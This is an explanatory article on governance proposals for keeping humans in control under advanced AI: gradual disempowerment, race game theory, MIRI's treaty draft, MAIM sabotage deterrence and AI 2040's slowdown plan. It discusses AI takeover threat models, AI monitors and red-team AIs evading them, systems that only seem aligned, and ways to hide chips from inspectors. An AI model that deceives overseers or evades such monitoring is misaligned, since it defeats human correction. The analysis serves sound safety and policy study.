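# Proposals for Keeping Humans in Control of Collective Decisions Under Advanced AI

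## What human control over collective outcomes means, and how it could be lost

Human control over collective outcomes is people's ability to decide together what kind of society they live in and to bring it about. Collective outcomes are the results a society produces jointly, such as its laws, the distribution of income, war and peace, and the direction of technology. People shape these outcomes through elections, purchases, courts and public argument, and also because firms, armies and governments cannot run without human work. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken all of these forms of influence. Researchers, AI companies and governments have proposed remedies ranging from a treaty against building the most capable systems to rules that keep institutions dependent on people.

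*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines people as being in control when they can set goals they could plausibly reach, and then reach them reliably. Most writing on AI uses "control" more narrowly, to mean whether operators can constrain what a particular system does. Control in the broader sense requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and component parts whose goals do not conflict with those of the whole. In a democracy, people sense through statistics and a free press, decide through elections and parliaments, and intervene through taxes, police and courts. If this loop stops working, people can lose control even if no AI system gains it. Control always belongs to a particular person or group, so a ministry can keep control of its budget while voters lose control of the ministry.

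Every AI system could therefore obey its owner while people in general lose influence. For example, if every firm ran on AI systems that did exactly what management asked, firms could stop hiring. No workers would be left to strike, and a government funded by taxes on those firms would have less reason to listen to its voters. An engineer checking the systems one by one would find nothing wrong. Looking at people one by one would not reveal the loss either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, distinguishes the disempowerment of individual users from structural disempowerment, since someone may see the world accurately and act on their own values but still live in a world that those values do not shape.

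### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how such a loss could happen. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. It does not require AI systems to plan it, nor does it require superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task.

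The argument starts from why economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well so far. One reason is that people can influence them explicitly, through levers such as votes and consumer choice. The other is that these systems have depended on people. A state that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably loyal, whatever its rulers would prefer. A firm that needs workers has to pay wages, which become the demand that other firms compete to satisfy. Cultures also depend on people, because a culture that ruins its adherents runs short of people to carry it on.

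AI removes the dependence. Once machines do a job better or more cheaply, a manager or minister who goes on using people pays for the choice, and rivals with fewer scruples take their place. The same pressure operates in each domain:

- In the economy, wages shrink, and with them the power of workers to withhold labour and of consumers to direct production.
- In the state, a treasury that draws its revenue from AI profits has little fiscal reason to keep citizens represented, and automated security forces remove the old risk that soldiers will refuse an order.
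- In culture, machine-made articles, art and companions compete with human ones, and an idea can spread whether or not the people who hold it thrive.

Kulveit and colleagues expect damage in one domain to spread to others, which makes it harder to use an intact domain to repair a damaged one, for example by taxing AI firms to support household incomes. Firms that gain from replacing people can spend part of the gain on lobbying and persuasion. Friendlier laws and opinions then permit more replacement, and citizens with less income and less reliable information are less able to object. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human control could become effectively irreversible and, because human flourishing requires a lot of resources, could even end in extinction. They sketch some remedies but concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

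The weakest part of this argument is probably the historical claim that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests *only* because they needed human participation. Modern states spend heavily on pensioners, who neither work nor fight. But pensioners vote, and the workers who fund them expect to grow old, so the example does not settle whether states would keep supporting people if they no longer needed workers.

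*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models when AI's dependence on people protects them. Humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. AI makes each unit more productive in human hands by a factor *s*, so people need only a share 1/*s* to be as well off as they were before AI. If *s* is 4, people need a quarter, which leaves three quarters for the AI side. An AI population with no concern for people would do better under this division only if it could produce less than three quarters as much without them. If it could produce more than that, exchange alone would no longer protect people. They would have to rely on the losses they could impose on the AI side, which Mohseni assumes will shrink relative to its output, or on the AI's alignment, meaning how far its goals include human welfare.

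Some economists and AI executives doubt that this point will arrive. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that well-paid work could survive even if AI were better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. Smith allows an exception if it becomes profitable to use the energy that sustains people for more computing. The model describes what follows if independence comes, not whether it will. It also applies to obedient AI systems with no goals of their own, in which case the other party is the group of people who own them.

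Evidence that humans could lose control does not by itself show that the loss would be permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call humanity permanently disempowered only if it has lost both meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic way to recover that influence, even if people live in comfort. Delegating decisions to machines does not meet this definition as long as people can still overrule or replace the machines. The danger is lock-in, a state that later generations cannot change.

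### Whether the people at the top would lose power too

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI-enabled coups, accepted much of this argument but disputed its conclusion. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Davidson points out that if machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. Human owners would still decide what culture to pay for. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and with truthful AI advisers they would see their own disempowerment coming and have every reason to prevent it. In Davidson's view, the argument points to a severe concentration of power among humans. Davidson guesses that a world in which *everyone* loses power, even though engineers have solved the technical alignment problem, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration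 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that ownership and taxation both rest on the state, so moving people from wages to dividends makes everything depend on the institution whose incentives are in doubt. Another defender of the paper added that a worker who loses their savings can still earn, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Formal title doesn't guarantee a say either. British officials still collect customs in the monarch's name, as their predecessors did in the thirteenth century, but the monarch no longer sets the duties or decides how to spend them. Kulveit expects AI systems inside a ministry to serve the ministry, while the humans nominally in charge just sign things off. Whoever produces most of a culture also shapes what its consumers want, so consumers' spending power is a weaker check than it looks.

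A fair objection to the monarchy example is that English kings lost their powers through a beheading and a deposition, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss. Kulveit's point about property seems stronger, and Davidson's question of why a small, well-informed elite would fail to protect itself remains open. The dispute matters less for most people than it first appears, since both sides describe a future in which ordinary citizens have lost their leverage. But it matters a good deal for the choice of remedy, because an agreement among a handful of leaders could prevent the outcome Kulveit fears and have no effect on the one Davidson fears, or even hasten it.

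### Why one actor cannot easily hold back alone

If competition causes the problem, the obvious response is to compete less, but whoever slows down first may lose. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assigns payoffs to this choice for two rival states that can each pause their most advanced AI programs or continue them. Two frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, face a similar choice. The first number in each cell is the first actor's payoff.

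| | Second actor holds back | Second actor races |
|---|---|---|
| **First actor holds back** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **First actor races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The figures come from simple assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each side, and strategic control of the future is worth 4. The two sides share control equally unless one races alone and takes it all. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a side's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each side therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, while a side that races alone gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan has no evidence for the values placed on survival and control and presents them as an illustration.

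In each column, racing is the better choice. If the other side holds back, racing gives a side 3.2, compared with 2.5 for holding back. If the other side races, the values are 1.0 and 0.6. Both sides therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A leader can still pause alone for a while. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind gets about four fifths of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. Those discoveries stop when the leader pauses, so the follower needs about twelve months to catch up.

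Verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply, can make restraint the better choice. Suppose both sides agree to pause, and each has a probability *q* of catching the other's secret advance in time to restart its own program. A side that cheats gets 1.0, the value of the ordinary race, if it is caught and 3.2 if it is not. Cheating is then worth 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) on average, which equals the 2.5 from honest restraint when *q* is about 32 percent. Above that, restraint is worth more. The threat to restart is believable because the side that discovers the cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting. If sanctions also reduced a caught cheater's outcome by 1.0, a detection probability of about 22 percent would be enough, provided the other side really would impose them.

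A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, but a party reckless enough to try anyway would still succeed about two times in three. Monitoring also costs money, and neither side will spend more on it than the agreement is worth to them, which here is 1.5 (2.5 minus 1.0). With twelve months to catch a breakout, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs each side about 0.86. Even if both spent the full 1.5, a secret advance would escape timely detection about half the time.

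The agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time. In Gan's model, compute (the computing power used to train or run AI) keeps growing during a pause, so a cheat who starts later catches up sooner. Catching up takes twelve months at the beginning of the pause, but under six after two years. Deterrence then needs more frequent findings, and in the example it costs more than the agreement is worth after about nineteen months. Cheaper monitoring postpones that date. Even before then, mutual racing remains a stable outcome, since a state that expects the other to race will race.

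In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) question whether the prisoner's dilemma is the right game. In their model, the harm from losing control of superintelligence can exceed the whole benefit of winning the race. If states fear that harm enough, pausing is in each state's own interest whatever its rival does. If they fear it somewhat less, each state wants to pause if the other does and races only out of distrust. Gan's formulas also remove the temptation to cheat if racing alone carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 20 percent, because its payoff drops from 3.2 to 2.2, below the 2.5 from joint restraint. Roussel and colleagues also find a case in which a clear front-runner pauses and the laggard takes the opportunity to race. They think the fear is rising, and cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence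 until it is demonstrably safe, though polling of citizens doesn't show how governments weigh the risk.

Something similar holds for companies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that care only about profit and would go out of business in a disaster. When the risk of disaster is low, both race. When it is high, only pacing can be sustained, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their internal models can do, because a firm that cheats then builds a larger lead before the other responds.

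Racing can also be better for both sides than mutual caution. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two reckless players earn 2 each per round and two careful ones earn 1 each, before counting any risk of disaster. Joint caution has the higher payoff only when the risk that reckless players build up can exceed about 13 percent. Parties who disagree about the size of that risk may therefore fail to agree, well before anyone has a chance to cheat.

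### Recursive self-improvement and the proposed remedies

All of these calculations assume that people have time to notice and respond. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same, could take that time away because each generation helps shorten the wait for the next. In Gan's scenario, moving at full speed from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes eighteen months. The first half of that progress takes about fifteen months and the second half about three. A legislature that needs a year to pass a law could start debating it during the early stage and not vote until after the final stage was over.

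The proposed remedies fall into four groups. The first, slowdowns agreed by treaty or among developers, addresses the race directly and gives institutions time to adapt. The second limits self-improvement and self-copying by AI systems, the processes most likely to outpace human supervision. The third, which is more ambitious, gives AI a place in government as a guardian that enforces rules people have set, an office-holder, or a delegate that argues, negotiates or votes on a person's behalf. The fourth uses rules to try to keep institutions dependent on people even where machines could do the work.

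Every proposal has to be judged on whether the parties would agree to it, whether it can be enforced, and what its drawbacks are. Agreement depends on whether each party prefers the deal to the race it would otherwise face. Enforcement depends on how likely a violation is to be caught while there is still time to act, and on whether someone is willing to act. The drawbacks include the expense of inspectors, the benefits forgone, and the power given to those who run the arrangement.

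## A treaty to halt work toward superintelligence: the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has drafted a complete treaty to halt work toward superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that keeps AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. People could still use existing AI systems. Scher and colleagues published a shorter conference version in July 2026.

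The treaty's drafters mainly fear that a superintelligence with goals of its own will suddenly take power and kill everyone. They note that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and they consider a halt the only acceptable response. They add that a halt would help with mass unemployment and concentrated power, so people who doubt the extinction argument could still support it.

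The treaty would help less with gradual disempowerment than with a takeover. Firms could still replace workers with existing models, and the draft encourages specialised AI for uses such as industrial automation. A halt would slow the growth in the number of jobs machines can do, giving legislatures time to respond, but it would not restore any leverage that workers or voters had already lost.

### Two governments, each with a veto

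An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and either could block any decision. Under the Council, a technical body would track chips, coordinate inspections and interpret the research rules. Its director-general could tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. Other states could join the coalition, and the Council could consult them, but they would have no vote unless the Council admitted them as members.

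Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because the United States and China lead AI development. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years if only those two countries paused. The coalition therefore has to include nearly every country, and they expect the United States and China to bring the others in with access to chips, offers of security and, if necessary, sanctions.

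*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but a different governing body. Its council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. Most decisions need only a majority, so no single government could block an inspection of its own territory. But the United States and China would have to accept that other states could outvote them, which makes them less likely to sign.

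### The limits on training

The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs during the run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

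Scher and colleagues cap the computation used in training because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, though a limit on abilities would be more direct. They deliberately set the cap low, to leave room for algorithms to improve before a training run under the cap becomes dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the cap. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

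A developer who wants to train a model between the two thresholds must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing, and the run may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities look worrying. It can also make exceptions, including above the cap, for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

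The MIRI draft's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP appeared earlier in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which proposed banning the development, possession and use of systems above it and regulating those above 10²¹ FLOP. Scher and colleagues restrict only the further training of existing models, because developers have already released many of them for anyone to download. Miotti left the inspection system to later negotiations, and most of what the MIRI draft adds concerns how to check that states comply.

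### Finding the chips and watching what they do

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

Existing chips are harder to monitor. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find every cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, place it in a declared facility and submit a register of locations and, where available, serial numbers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover well-funded university laboratories but very few private individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their present owners.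 Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The working timetable in the appendix is slower than the 120 days in the treaty text. Authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Reaching the smallest clusters would take about two years. Most of the world's AI chips are in a few large sites, so most of the capacity would still be monitored early.

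Inspectors then need to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Training requires the chips to exchange far more data, so slow cables between them would make large-scale training impractical while still allowing inference. Inspectors could also measure power and heat, install cameras, and rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results match. If none of this gives enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off.

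The sixteen-chip limit has to be low enough that nobody can reach the training cap on unregistered hardware in a useful amount of time. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that in practice, sixteen chips deliver

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

Dividing 10²⁴ by this rate gives about 1.56 × 10⁸ seconds, so an unregistered cluster would take almost five years to break the rule. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50 percent utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed.

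Better algorithms reduce the time needed to train a model of a given capability. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the computation required falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows how long the same sixteen chips, at 40 percent utilisation, would need to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train when the treaty begins.

| Years of algorithmic progress | FLOP needed | Time on sixteen H100s |
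|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 201 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 22 days |

Shortly after the fourth year, the run would need less than 10²² FLOP, and the developer would not even have to report it. The technical body could lower the thresholds, but then it would have to register ever smaller clusters. Eventually the treaty would have to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

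### The ban on research

For this reason the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading a training run across many sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would classify each topic as controlled, meaning researchers could continue under supervision, or banned. States could not fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

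Each state would give a domestic agency the power to penalise violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad, and confidentiality agreements could not silence them.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge. Any of them could come up with an important idea. One idea, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary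 progress.

### Would it be sufficient if adopted today?

Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today". They wrote this in November 2025 and repeated it in the conference version, but they admit that governments are not willing to adopt the measures.

The draft treaty would be most effective against a large secret data centre. A single H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so 10,000 of them use about as much as a small town and release that energy as heat. Satellites can detect the heat and the power lines. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites of that size, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

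Smuggled chips complicate this. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. If 10,000 of these stayed hidden, between 1 and 10 percent, and ran at 40 percent utilisation, they would reach the training cap in about three days. In a year they would perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than a hundred times the cap. A government could try to avoid detection by splitting them among ten sites of 1,000 chips each, in the range where Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone would notice. Training across separate sites is harder, which is why the draft bans research on how to do it. Hiding chips would also take many people, any of whom might talk. In Gan's model of two rival states, a 32 percent chance of timely detection was enough to deter cheating, and a project of this size may well face a higher chance. But deterrence cannot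 guarantee the draft's aim, which is to prevent even one success.

How long the cap would remain safe depends on the research ban. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need. Suppose, for illustration, that it would take 10²⁷ FLOP with the methods available when the treaty begins. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the requirement falls to the cap of 10²⁴ in a little over six years. If the ban slows the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, it takes about seventeen years. A halt lasting decades therefore needs a research ban that works very well, but inspectors would find the ban harder to check than any other part of the plan. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could develop a new approach to AI, and there might be little warning. A different proposal, AI 2040's Plan A, would keep research open so that others can see what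 each developer is doing.

The draft's most serious weakness is probably that it controls training much more tightly than inference. Scher and colleagues could accept this because, as of August 2025, running existing models did not seem likely to contribute much to building superintelligence. They also write that once AI can do a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to supervise what models are used for as well as how developers train them, and that they do not know how difficult this would be. Models have improved considerably since August 2025. A treaty signed now would leave those stronger models running in approved data centres, where they could look for better algorithms without a banned training run or a human researcher for officials to interview. The claim that the draft's controls would be sufficient was plausible for the models of 2025, but a treaty adopted today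 would need much stronger controls on inference.

### What happens to violators and outsiders

A country that suspects another of a violation can ask it for an explanation, which it must give within five days. The suspecting country can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and each country must accept up to twenty such visits a year.

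But a challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council. As long as the Council consists of the United States and China, either could veto an inspection on its own soil, and the host also has a say in who the inspectors are. The Council also needs unanimous consent to decide whether someone has broken the treaty. The formal procedures would therefore work well against a third country but poorly against the two states with the most chips. Scher and colleagues rely on American and Chinese intelligence services to watch each other independently, with access to everything the technical body learns.

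The draft allows a state to take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is working toward superintelligence. These include sabotaging systems by cyberattack, seizing chips and, as a last resort, launching military strikes on data centres. Sanctions and diplomacy should come first unless there is no time. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate. A nuclear-armed state seems very unlikely to keep that promise after an airstrike on its territory, so the provision is more believable against weaker countries.

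Scher and colleagues mention less violent alternatives that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that permanently disable the chips. They could also require new chips to carry a lock that disables them unless several governments keep renewing its licence. Either method would make punishment easier to carry out and therefore more credible, but each government would have to trust its rival not to use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

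States outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and they would face the same Protective Actions as members. This would give them a reason to join. A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender or destroy its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply.

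### What earlier treaties could check

Scher and colleagues borrow most of their provisions from arms control. They say the precedents show that such measures are politically possible, which does not mean the measures would work for AI. The following comparison draws on the history they give for each article.

| Treaty | What the parties could check | What they could not check, or only with help |
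|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests, which the treaty therefore left legal |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | More than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with cameras, sensors and seals | Undeclared sites in Iran and North Korea, for which inspectors used intelligence from member states |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Vehicles leaving former missile factories, by weighing and sometimes x-ray | The inside of the trucks and factories at those monitored gates |
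| START I (1991) | Missiles and warheads, through hundreds of inspections | Missile performance, without flight data from the state running the test |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | 97 declared production facilities | Undeclared sites, unless a member requested a challenge inspection |

Large data centres fit this pattern fairly well because, like missile factories and enrichment plants, they are big, expensive and fixed in place, and inspectors can seal and film them. The draft's cap has a precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of warships to get below agreed limits.

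Research fits poorly into the model of earlier arms-control treaties. The negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because they could not reliably detect them. Scher and colleagues cannot leave out research, because better algorithms would undo the limits on computing. Their precedents for controlling ideas are mostly national laws. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued a magazine over an article on the hydrogen bomb, but then dropped the case.

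Nuclear treaties can also succeed despite some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. People generally still count the treaty as a success because more countries might have built them without it. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so they hold their own agreement to a much higher standard, which none of their precedents has met.

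### Enforcement by threatened sabotage

States might also stop each other without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. It would threaten to wreck the rival's project, first by covert sabotage and cyberattack and, if those failed, by striking the data centres. Each side holds back because it knows the other would respond this way.

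MAIM's main attraction is that it requires neither a signed agreement nor trust. Data centres are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, and most AI companies have weak security. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja propose that fully autonomous AI research should be one trigger for sabotage. They expect the threat of sabotage to move governments toward inspections over time, since governments will not accept intrusive monitoring without a strong reason.

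Hendrycks and Khoja also answer several critics. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and colleagues object that a state whose project is sabotaged loses about as much as it would by stopping voluntarily, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would also have to spend heavily on protecting the project, which would slow the work, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions and justify a stronger response. This is a good argument that MAIM would delay a determined state, but a weaker argument that MAIM would stop one. Hendrycks and Khoja do not claim that MAIM has to prevent superintelligence to be useful, and they hope it will hold for some years until something more stable replaces it.

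David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, warned that if self-improving AI systems could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, a rival would notice too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. The timing matters because, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out, the strategy assumes a stage of AI progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability would also require each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better protection against hackers and saboteurs could leave missiles as the only remaining threat, which would be dangerously unstable.

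Both camps cite Iran. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer program called Stuxnet to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and in June 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Sabotage delayed the programme but did not end it. Fifteen years of intermittent attacks may be tolerable against a nuclear programme, but they would be a poor model for stopping superintelligence, because its developers would need to succeed only once.

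Under the treaty, as under MAIM, the United States and China would ultimately restrain each other by the threat of sabotage, because of the veto on the Executive Council. The treaty adds information, which should make war by mistake less likely. Inspectors can show that a suspicious building is harmless, a numerical cap makes the limit clear to everyone, and an attacker has to say what would end the attack. The treaty would also stop general-purpose AI from advancing at all, whereas MAIM is meant to stop one state from dominating the others and would allow a good deal of AI development short of that, including the automation that causes gradual disempowerment.

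### How the halt would end and what it would cost

The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have had several years of success, experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse. Political leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and concentrated power first. Development would then resume in a single project under global monitoring.

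These conditions appear in the paper but not in the treaty's articles, and nobody has the job of deciding when they have been met. Lifting the halt would presumably need an amendment, which requires both the United States and China to agree. Either country could therefore keep the restrictions in place indefinitely, whatever the evidence, unless the other broke the treaty or withdrew. A halt meant to keep people's future open could become hard to reverse. Scher and colleagues would rather plan for a long halt and shorten it later, since a short one might end before anyone had solved the problem.

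They also acknowledge that the world would give up benefits from more capable AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, inspections might leak commercial and military secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They do not estimate the size of any of these losses. They concede that governments could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers, but they think a private company in sole control of a superintelligence would be a greater danger.

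A halt has broad political support in principle. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that Hendrycks directs, reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. In a poll released with the statement, about two in three American adults took a similar view.

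The writer Dean Ball and others objected that the statement did not explain how a prohibition would work. The MIRI draft, which appeared the following month, gives one answer, and the conference version by Scher and colleagues presents it as one. But people who agree that superintelligence should wait may not accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres, a ban on some kinds of research, or airstrikes on countries that refuse to comply. The poll also leaves out China, whose consent matters as much as America's. Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They suggest that the two start with smaller steps, such as tracking their own chips, setting up secure channels between officials and notifying each other before large training runs. These steps would be useful even if no treaty followed, and would make a later one quicker to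 put into effect.

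## A ten-year slowdown with open research: AI 2040, Plan A

The United States and China could also agree to let AI keep improving, but much more slowly. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes year by year how such a deal might work. The group is known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or in permanent rule by a few people. It calls the new scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, but the two governments delay it until 2040.

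Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, explained it at length in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July. The plan has four principles:

- Buy time. Governments prohibit rapid recursive self-improvement, so AI advances at roughly the pace of the past two decades.
- Make research transparent. Companies publish how they train their models.
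- Spread AI widely. Several companies in several countries reach similar abilities, and nobody gets a monopoly.
- Keep progress reversible. If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the data centres they have built since it began.

Kokotajlo considers the first principle the most important. The third mostly follows from the first two, because competitors can catch up when the leaders go slowly and publish their methods.

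| Period | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The deal begins, and all training of new models stops for about six months |
| 2030–2033 | Training resumes cautiously, while the world's compute grows about fivefold a year |
| 2032–2033 | The economy grows by about 85 percent a year |
| Mid-2030s | AI matches the best human experts in nearly every profession, and governments halt further improvement |
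| 2036–2037 | Only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs |
| 2040 | Superintelligence arrives, after researchers have solved alignment |

Plan A would halt AI progress at expert level in the 2030s because people can still judge the work of such systems. AI systems from several companies would monitor every AI at work, while others tried to evade this monitoring to expose its weaknesses. Researchers would then retrain and redesign the models until they were reliably honest. Vast numbers of these expert-level systems, thinking perhaps a hundred times faster than people, would look for a way to make superintelligence safe. If they found none, governments could extend the halt indefinitely.

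Kokotajlo reports that researchers at MIRI expect this sequence to fail early, with officials approving systems that only seem aligned. The AI Futures Project agrees that this is the most likely way for its plan to fail. It still prefers a slowdown to a full halt, mainly because it expects any deal to break down eventually, perhaps when a new president takes office, and a slowdown that makes progress on alignment does not have to last as long. Kokotajlo might support a halt instead if it became clear that such agreements could hold for decades.

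### Open research as a check on the other side

Under Plan A each country regulates its own companies, and every other country can see whether it does. A supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, divides data centres into two kinds. Some would only run finished models for customers, whose ordinary conversations could stay private. Others would do all the training and research, and American and Chinese monitoring devices would log what happened inside them. Anyone could read the code and the results, or buy time on the machines and run experiments on a half-trained model.

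The main exception is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. To prevent this, the supplement proposes limiting the data leaving a research site to about one megabyte per second and posting a copy of all of it on the internet. Smuggling out five terabytes of weights would then take 5 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days of using the whole connection in public view. The limit would not protect the ideas behind the models, since a written description of a new algorithm could get out in about a second, but the plan calls for those ideas to be public anyway.

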